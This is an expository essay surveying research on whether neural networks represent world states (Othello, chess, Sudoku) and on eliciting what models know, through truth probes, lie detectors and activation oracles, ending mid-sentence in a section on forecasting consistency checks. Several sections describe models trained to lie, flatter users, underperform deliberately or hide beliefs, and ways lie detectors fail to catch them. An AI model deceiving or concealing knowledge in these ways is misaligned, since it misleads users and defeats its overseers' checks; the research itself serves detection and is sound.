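In Othello, a move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without the games that began with it. The copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, so the network wasn't simply repeating memorised games.

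They then trained probes to read the colour of each disc. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe had hardly any advantage on the untrained network, so its greater flexibility alone didn't explain its success on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

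A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised the linear probe's best accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6% by changing the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

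colour = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when the network contains everything needed to work out the colours. The earlier result came from probing for the players' description of the board when the network used a different one.

The untrained network in this second study gave only about 35% accuracy, which is worse than always answering "empty", so it is too easy a baseline to beat. The earlier study's figure of about 73% is fairer, and 99.6% is well above that too.

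### Editing the activations

A probe may read a fact that has no effect on the network's output, just as a mechanic can tell how fast an engine is running from its sound, though muffling the sound wouldn't slow the car. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations partway through the computation and letting the network finish.

Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, and repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from before the edit. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The edited network made 0.12 such errors per board on average, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that can't arise in a legal game, it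 averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without. The network can't have seen any of these boards in training, which makes them especially good evidence.

Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change with a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αw,

where w is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per board. Similar edits work in some explicit world models. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) found that two learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong use the game state that probes can read from them.

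An edit also needs controls, because a large enough edit in any direction may change a network's output. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares each intended edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. It also requires the edit to leave unrelated facts unchanged.

Beckmann and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Manhattan taxi network. They changed the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination, from which the taxi would need a different turn. The network chose that turn in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% after they inserted a random intersection and 0% without an edit. The edits used the average activations for each intersection. A linear probe could read the taxi's position with 98.1% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions worked at most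 59% of the time. The best direction for reading a fact may therefore not be the one the network uses.

A network may also use a fact for only part of its work. Nanda and colleagues expected the Othello network to finish computing the board state in an early layer and choose legal moves in a later one. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves first, and this became more common towards the end. Editing its representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors per board. They suspected that the network also had a shortcut for the endgame, when nearly every empty square is a legal move.

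### Many local rules

Reading and editing show that the Othello network has a board and uses it, but not how it works out the board. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the same kind of network, found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when someone plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. The shift is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct it.

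Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that can each make a particular move legal. Individual neurons in three of the network's layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the corresponding move's probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15 points, so those neurons had been suppressing the move.

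The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. A reader pointed out that a transformer would struggle to use the obvious one, which updates the board after each move, because it can't feed the finished board for one move back into the early layers that process the next. A collection of local rules may be close to the best such a network can do. But these rules, which usually correct each other's mistakes, may fail to do so in unfamiliar positions.

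### The chess boards

Balogh and Jelasity found much less evidence that chess models use the boards that can be decoded from them with probes. They applied a linear probe to the last layer of each of their 24 models and concluded that the decoded board had no causal role in most of the models.

Their first evidence came from the adversarial games described earlier. If a model used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, White should be able to provoke illegal moves by steering the game towards positions that confuse the probe. In all 12 models trained on random games, this strategy provoked illegal moves less often than random play did.

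They also checked the illegal moves that this attack provoked. A model relying on a mistaken board should choose moves that are legal on that board. In the models trained on the three largest datasets, at most 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the mistaken board. In the other models, the share was as high as 58%, so some of those models may well use the board.

In a third test, they calculated how the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the probe's answer, and how to improve the predicted move. The two changes were almost perpendicular in every model, so improving the probe's answer would do almost nothing for the predicted move, and vice versa. Finally, they trained some models and probes together. For the model trained on 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to nearly 100%, but the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games,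 compared with 97.2% before.

These tests are less direct than the Othello edits because none of them changes the board inside the network and then checks the move. They also cover only the last layer, and by then a model may already have used a board from an earlier layer to choose its move, leaving only a trace for the probe to read. The probes also used black and white as labels, which were harder to read in Othello. The results are good evidence against trusting a board just because a probe can read it from the last layer, but they don't show that chess models choose moves without any board.

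### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible question and still work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's answer to every input.

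One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. It draws a skull. The researchers then used ordinary gradient descent to train a second network, with the same arrangement of layers, to copy the picture. The two skulls look identical.

Left–right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the two halves match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas changing one in the copy produces meaningless distortions.

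No test question can reveal this difference, but it may matter once someone trains the network further. Kumar and colleagues predict that a network organised like the copy will learn new things less easily and generalise less well where training data are sparse. For large models, this is still a conjecture. One possible sign they cite is that, in all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-3 is now very old, and they acknowledge that such signs become harder to find as models grow.

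### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

A network's internals are more useful to an evaluator if they let her predict how it will answer a new kind of question. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the second, the parentheses must also be properly nested, so ")(" is valid only under the first rule.

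Every network scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of string. On strings where the rules disagree, some networks counted, others checked the nesting, and a few used only the first symbol. These few can't have used the same rule on familiar strings, because that rule gets a quarter of them wrong. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training and the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

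The researchers tried to predict which rule a network would follow by looking at its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier symbol, on familiar strings only. In some networks, attention picked out the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when the researchers disabled the parts that produced this pattern, they found that some of those parts had made the network less likely to follow that rule. The pattern was a useful sign of what a network would do, even where it wasn't the cause. The researchers could tell how reliable the sign was only because they had tested the whole population on strings where the two rules give different answers.

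Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made more detailed predictions about a single network. They had traced the taxi network's illegal turns to a weak signal for the true intersection and interference from the patterns for other intersections. If they were right, creating those conditions on a trip that was going well should cause illegal turns. They weakened the signal and added noise in cases where the network had the right position and a legal first choice, and the network then made illegal turns.

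The account also predicts that strengthening the signal will help. When the researchers added the correct intersection's pattern after each move, the share of long trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Many detour trips still failed, either because the repair was too weak or because the account leaves something out.

The ordinary test missed the problem partly because the network gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. When it mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal.

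A third approach is to turn the network into a readable program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate a small transformer into an equivalent but enormous program. They then remove the parts that hardly affect the output and replace others with simple standard operations. The resulting program is often short enough to read. One example counts symbols to find the most common one. Since the program isn't tied to one input length, an evaluator can use it to predict what the network should do with strings longer than any she has tried.

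A program counted as faithful if its answers matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs. The method often worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training, and failed on networks that couldn't. A failed extraction might therefore be a warning sign, though the translation into a program also relies on an approximation that tends to hold better for networks that can handle longer inputs.

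If a network is right 95% of the time, a program that is always right will agree with it on 95% of inputs but reproduce none of its errors. Partial explanations of networks, which researchers call circuits, have a similar problem in practice. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it tested reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its particular wrong ones, and it recommends scoring the wrong answers separately. For predicting failures, that score is more useful than the overall one.

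### Facts nobody has labelled

Training a probe requires labels, so an evaluator can look only for facts she already knows how to describe. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) give an example of what she might miss in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. Their transformer completely solved 97.5% of new Sudoku puzzles, but linear probes trained to read the digit in each cell reached at most about 80% accuracy. An evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the network represented the grid only roughly.

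The network had organised the puzzle differently, and probes for facts such as "column 3 already contains a 7" were perfectly accurate in its middle layers. These facts determine which digits can go in an empty cell, but not always which digit a filled cell contains. When the researchers edited the activations so that a digit seemed to be already present in a cell's row, column and box, the network's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

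Even for these probes, the share of fully correct readings fell towards zero as the puzzle went on. The researchers had trained them at the start of puzzles, when most digits were missing. The probes' directions still separated "present" from "absent" perfectly later on, but the cut-offs between the two no longer suited a nearly full grid. A probe therefore needs to be tested on the kind of situation where the evaluator means to rely on it.

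Kniazev and Fijalkow could guess the right facts to probe for because they knew the rules of Sudoku. But an astronomer in 1840 with a network that predicted the orbit of Uranus would have had no list of Neptune's positions to train a probe on, even if the network represented the unknown planet's pull. Today's evaluators may be in the same position with a model of the economy or the immune system, if the model relies on concepts that nobody has named. They can't tell from a failed probe whether the network lacks a fact or represents it in other terms.

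A full account of the mechanism would show which quantities the network computes and how they determine its answer, without anyone having to guess the right labels in advance. It could therefore reveal a mistake that no test question had exposed. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes a transformer designed to be converted into readable code after training. In one case, the code correctly counts seven occurrences of a symbol but cannot output seven, so anyone reading it can see that it will fail on every such input.

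Researchers can also use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for it, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that these proofs so far cover only small models. For the system guarding the diamond, even a partial account would help if it showed that the answer to "is the diamond there?" depends only on the predicted video. The owners would know not to trust that answer when someone might have tampered with the camera, although they still wouldn't know where the diamond was.

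## Getting a model to report what it knows where nobody can check

Suppose the system guarding the diamond represents where the diamond is. Its owners still need a way to extract that information, including after thefts that no person would have noticed. They could train the system to answer honestly, or train a second model to read its activations. Either way, they can train and score only on cases where they know the answer, so they need some reason to think that honesty carries over to the other cases.

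### Christiano's experiment

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed studying this with ordinary language models. In his setup, a model learns to predict both English and French text without a large set of translations. It should know a good deal about what French sentences mean, because meaning helps it predict the next word. Its trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences, but they don't speak French. They can look up grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but they can't check answers about tone, such as whether a writer is angry or sad.

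The trainers can still recognise the right kind of answer. If they ask whether the writer is angry or sad and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry", it hasn't answered the question. If it replies that the word "fin" suggests sadness, the answer is plausible but may be wrong. So the trainers reward accurate answers where they can check them and plausible answers about tone.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
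|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses it to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
| Trainers reward plausible answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Trainers reward accurate answers | yes | yes | no |

After training, bilingual experts grade the answers about tone. As with the models of Alice, training for plausibility leaves only models that answer truthfully or give convincing false answers. Christiano doubted that accuracy would carry over without the plausibility training. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

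The experiment tests reporting, whereas the hospital's test on children also tests knowledge. A model trained only on adults may fail on children because it never learned how illness affects them. The language model already uses tone to predict text, so if its answers about tone are wrong, it probably hasn't learned to report that information. Christiano recommended the same control as in the hospital example, which is to train a second model on the held-back subject too.

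He wanted only three to five categories because the real problem has few steps, although machine learning usually generalises better from many. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a thorough analysis would catch. People never get the hardest questions right, so the trainers can reward only plausibility on those.

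Christiano's biggest concern was the text that language models have seen. It contains many honest explanations of French sentences and very little convincing nonsense about them. Fine-tuning might therefore bring out honest answers because they are familiar, which wouldn't help on a subject that no human understands. He suggested using a model that plays Go or StarCraft and learns to answer questions about the game without having read anything about it. He also didn't expect models like GPT-3 to become human simulators, so a good result with one of them would not have ruled out that danger.

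### Truth probes

An evaluator can also try to bypass the model's answers with a truth probe, which is trained to separate true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. It works like the probes for Othello boards and needs the same controls, but its labels are "true" and "false" instead of disc colours.

In the version used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the network reads a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its activations h at the full stop. If μ is the average of these activations over the training statements, the probe's estimate is

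P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the list of weights w, which researchers call a truth direction. The hope is that a direction fitted to statements people can check will also pick out the true ones among statements they can't.

Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the statements perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

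In an influential early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's own answers scored 0.95 without "Bob" in the prompt and 0.25 with it, such a probe would score about 0.87 with it. On questions harder than those in the probe's training set, it recovered 75% of the gap. This was encouraging evidence that a network can keep track of the right answer while giving a wrong one.

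### Harder statements and flattering lies

Tests in 2026 had more mixed results. Poulis and colleagues tried truth probes on four models, using statements that took different amounts of work to check. The easiest required one fact about a city. Others required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. The rest were equations with up to three operations.

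From the fourth layer on, a probe trained on single facts classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. It seems to have detected whether a sentence had the form true statements usually take, rather than whether it was true. In the middle layers it handled negation well, but it still transferred poorly to counting and arithmetic, which require the network to compute and store intermediate results. Probes trained directly on those tasks also found a truth direction, but only in later layers, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the poor transfer.

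Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the type of truth instead. Their probes transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but not to lies told to flatter a user. To collect such lies, the researchers asked a model science and maths questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched to the one the user preferred. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

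A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including flattery, did well on every one. The network therefore has a general truth direction, but ordinary true and false statements weren't enough to find it. A measure of similarity between probes trained on two different kinds of statement predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers from one kind to the other, with an R-squared of 0.98. But an evaluator with no labels for the second kind can't calculate it.

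Training models as assistants may cause part of the problem. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattery before that training and 0.62 after it. The model also may not rely on the general direction. Pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers.

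### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can only learn a distinction that its labels make. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to show how badly a probe can fail as a result. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
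| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If an evaluator trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the bit and the expected answer are the same in every example, so the labels don't determine which one the probe learns. With rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the bit and its AUROC for the expected answer always add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 by reward until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on allies scored 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still there, though an evaluator with only the first probes might have concluded that the model had learned to hide or erase it. The mixed probes had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate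 the effect of separating the labels. This is also an easy case for a probe, because the prompt contains the bit and the network may have kept a copy.

Even a perfect score on honest cases doesn't show that a probe will work on other cases. On one version of the prompt, two probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The same ambiguity lets a human simulator pass for an honest reporter.

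Published probes have similar weaknesses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false claims. The researchers then built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. In the second, truth conflicts with the most likely answer, and in the third, with the belief of the character the model is playing. Every earlier probe failed on at least one dataset.

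A new probe passed all three tests after the researchers expanded its training data to include true and false answers that conflicted with instructions. That is a real improvement, but the tests cover only the three alternatives to truth that the researchers had thought of, so a probe that passes could still be tracking a fourth.

Wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn those differences instead of correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove shortcuts like these. The researchers let a model answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to judge whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared with both words equally often, so neither the answer's style nor the word alone showed whether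 the word was right.

They trained these probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. The new probes beat ones trained on plain "correct" and "incorrect" labels in five of the six comparisons. A signal of correctness carries over between benchmarks in these small models, but it is weak. At an AUROC of 0.57, a probe ranks a wrong judgement above a right one 43% of the time. All three benchmarks consist of factual questions with known answers, so they differ from each other much less than grammar differs from tone.

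### Training models to answer honestly

Developers can train a model to report the truth, as an alternative to reading it from the model's activations. In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of doing this on models that behave dishonestly in different ways (32 models, according to the monthly review *AI Safety at the Frontier*). Their training data included conversations in which a model deceives someone and then admits it when asked.

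This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five settings that the training hadn't covered. In three of the five, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about one subject. Training it to be honest about unrelated subjects made it lie less about that one.

The gain requires training on situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. Training a model to answer that elephants are larger than mice corrects nothing, because it would have given that answer anyway. A related experiment by another group supports this. They trained a model to answer half of a set of factual questions wrongly and to admit its mistakes afterwards, which made it more honest elsewhere. When they kept the admissions but left out the training to answer wrongly, the effect practically disappeared, because the model already admitted its mistakes every time.

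Developers need examples of lies to correct, which is a serious obstacle on questions with unknown answers because they have to catch the model lying, and a human simulator would tell no lies they could catch. They could instead supply false answers themselves and train the model to admit that those answers are false. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better* compared the two sources by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4.1 on the same questions, and false answers that the model hadn't produced itself gave better results in new settings. This makes training data easier to collect, but it doesn't show that honesty would extend to a subject where the model has only ever been rewarded for sounding right.

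Wang and colleagues also tried to get the model to answer honestly inside special tags, even if its ordinary replies were dishonest. None of their attempts worked better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking for an honest answer.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) came closer to the design of Christiano's experiment, though they trained models to recognise lies rather than to answer accurately. They collected lies in 12 settings, including flattery, role-play and deliberately bad performance. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer to the same question in a neutral setting. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" on half of the kinds of lie and tested the models on the rest.

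AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on more kinds of lie didn't help. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Learning to spot one sort of false claim of inability helped with deliberately bad chess moves, but learning to spot factual lies didn't help with role-play. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

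The labels may explain part of the failure. When the researchers had GPT-5 review the labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed. A model playing a press officer who denies a product recall may not be lying in any useful sense, and a detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise role-play.

### Activation oracles

A truth probe gives only a yes or no, and only for a statement that someone has already thought of. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An evaluator could ask it what the other model is trying to do, without first listing the possible answers.

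Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, built an earlier version and worked out how to make training examples for it. They gave a model an instruction (for example, to talk like a pirate) and then a question (for example, what colour the sky is). They recorded the model's activations and trained a copy of it to answer questions about them, such as "How will the assistant speak?" In many examples they passed on only the activations from the question about the sky, because the copy could otherwise have read the word "pirate" more or less directly. The activations from the question still carry traces of the instruction, because the network uses earlier words when it processes later ones.

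Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on far more data, about a million examples. Some were of the pirate kind. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it was true, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations. To feed in an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to the same length:

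h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

To validate the oracles, the researchers tested them on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without using it. The researchers gave the oracle a model's activations from a prompt that didn't contain the word and asked it directly what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Other models followed a coded instruction that they had learned never to reveal. On those, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier activation method scored 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the models' text.

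These results are impressive because the oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. But it might have reconstructed the input text from the activations, then answered as any reader of that text would. That would make it close to a human simulator, and less useful than an oracle that reads the model's knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles read anything beyond the text by fine-tuning models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food. They then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, from which a reader couldn't have guessed the food. The oracles for open-weight models answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The oracles therefore do read something beyond the text, but not very much, since the fine-tuned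 models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

The oracles are often wrong, and they weren't trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) reports that about half of published oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles also have blind spots for particular concepts, which they can't put into words even when the activations contain them. An oracle's report of no hidden aim is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

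### Planted secrets and natural knowledge

Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers to the questions their models got wrong. Jayabahu chose the secret bit, and Karvonen and colleagues could look up every Taboo word. Every such experiment needs known answers to score the results against. The scores therefore measure how well a method recovers facts the experimenter already knows, often because she put them in the model.

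A model trained to say something false may not be lying when it says it. If researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green, it may still represent the sky as blue, but it may instead have come to represent it as green, or have learned to produce the sentence automatically. In the last two cases, a lie detector is right to find no lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

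Some kinds of training seem to change a model's beliefs more than others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes on models that played historical figures. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning a model on a character's answers raised the score of that character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. Training on harmful advice raised the scores of denials and endorsements of historical atrocities by 0.28. These results share the weaknesses of truth probes, but they suggest that some training changes what a model represents as true as well as what it writes.

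Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One believes that every user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. Asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were merely told to lie. On the 13 trained models, they scored 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, helped by the researchers' decision to keep only models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

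That selection is hard to avoid, because researchers can't prove that a model holds a hidden belief without detecting it somehow. They can therefore only build tests from lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses models that already conceal knowledge instead of planting secrets in them. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes give true ones, so they must have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions and compiled over 1,500 facts that good answers would contain. They took the facts from an uncensored model and had another model check them.

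They then fine-tuned the censored models to be honest on unrelated subjects. For the smaller model, the share of facts revealed over ten attempts at each question rose from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't touch the censored subjects, so the model must already have known these facts. It is less clear whether it learned to be honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also helped, though less, which suggests that further training of almost any kind may weaken the censorship. If so, a model trained on false and true answers alike would seem to become more honest. No method removed the false answers completely.

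The censored models also provide direct evidence that planted secrets can mislead an evaluator about which methods work on natural ones. One technique starts the user's next message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model complete it. This was the best text-only method on all three of the planted secrets that Karvonen and colleagues used for comparison. On the censored models, versions of it were among the worst methods and made the answers less honest than doing nothing.

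There are good reasons to expect planted secrets to differ from knowledge a model acquires naturally. Fine-tuning on one narrow secret can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations, which is why Karvonen and colleagues used models whose training mixed in ordinary conversation. Naturally acquired knowledge builds up over all of training and may be spread across many parts of the network. A planted secret also starts as a word or sentence the experimenter wrote, so it has a short description in human language. What a model has learned about an immune system may not have one, and an honest reporter would then need the long dictionary that Christiano worried about.

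The experiment on censored models is probably the closest so far to the real case, because the experimenters created neither the knowledge nor the lies. But it still differs considerably from that case. The web contains many honest accounts of the Tiananmen protests, so the models had true answers to copy, as they would for questions about French. The developers also had to recognise a forbidden subject to censor it.

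Christiano's proposed experiment with a Go program would remove the familiar text. A program that plays better than any professional has learned things about the game that nobody taught it, and people could train it to answer questions about simple positions that they understand. In harder positions, they could reward only answers that sound plausible to a good player. To check those answers, they could have strong programs play out many of the harder positions and see whether the groups of stones that the trained program had called safe survived.

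## Checking answers without an answer key

An evaluator can sometimes show that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. For example, a model's estimates should be equal for two patient records that list the same vaccinations in opposite orders, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. Probabilities obey many other rules of this kind.

### Three probabilities that can't all be right

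Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6, event B a probability of 0.5 if A happens, and both together a probability of 0.4. The rule that connects them is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3, not 0.4. At least one of the three numbers is wrong, and the evaluator knows this before anyone finds out whether A or B happens.

A trader could make money from the mistake if each probability were the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens. The "B if A" ticket comes with a refund if A doesn't happen. The trader sells one ticket on "A and B" for 40 cents, buys one on "B if A" for 50 cents, and buys half a ticket on A for 30 cents. The table shows the results in cents.

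| Outcome | "A and B" (sold) | "B if A" (bought) | Half of A (bought) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't happen | +40 | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| A happens, B doesn't | +40 | −50 | +20 | +10 |
| Both happen | −60 | +50 | +20 | +10 |

Lowering the third probability to 0.3, raising the first to 0.8, or raising the second to 0.67 would each remove the profit. At most one of the three resulting sets of probabilities can be right, and all of them may be wrong. For example, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 are consistent with each other, but the first is far too high if A is a flood with a true probability of 0.05.

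### Chess engines and early forecasters

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. When the true answers to a group of questions must satisfy a known relation, an evaluator can search for groups where the model's answers violate it.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so nobody can reliably check its ratings of individual positions, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. But rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so Leela's rating should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, then estimated that chance at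 0% after the move.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers searched deliberately for inconsistent positions, they found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

In a test of forecasts by GPT-4, now an old model, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Asking it to consider each question together with its opposite reduced that share to 2.9%, but didn't make its conditional probabilities any more consistent. Each type of check had its own scale, so results are hard to compare across types.

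### Scoring inconsistency

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores violations of ten checks on a common scale, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. In this hypothetical market, a market maker offers those probabilities as prices and adjusts them as people trade. A trader who moves a price from q to p earns ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't.

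The example above scores about 0.011, which the trader gets by moving the three prices to roughly 0.63, 0.56 and 0.35. The example only just fails, because Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A model gets about 0.01 for assigning 50% and 60% to opposite events.

They then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

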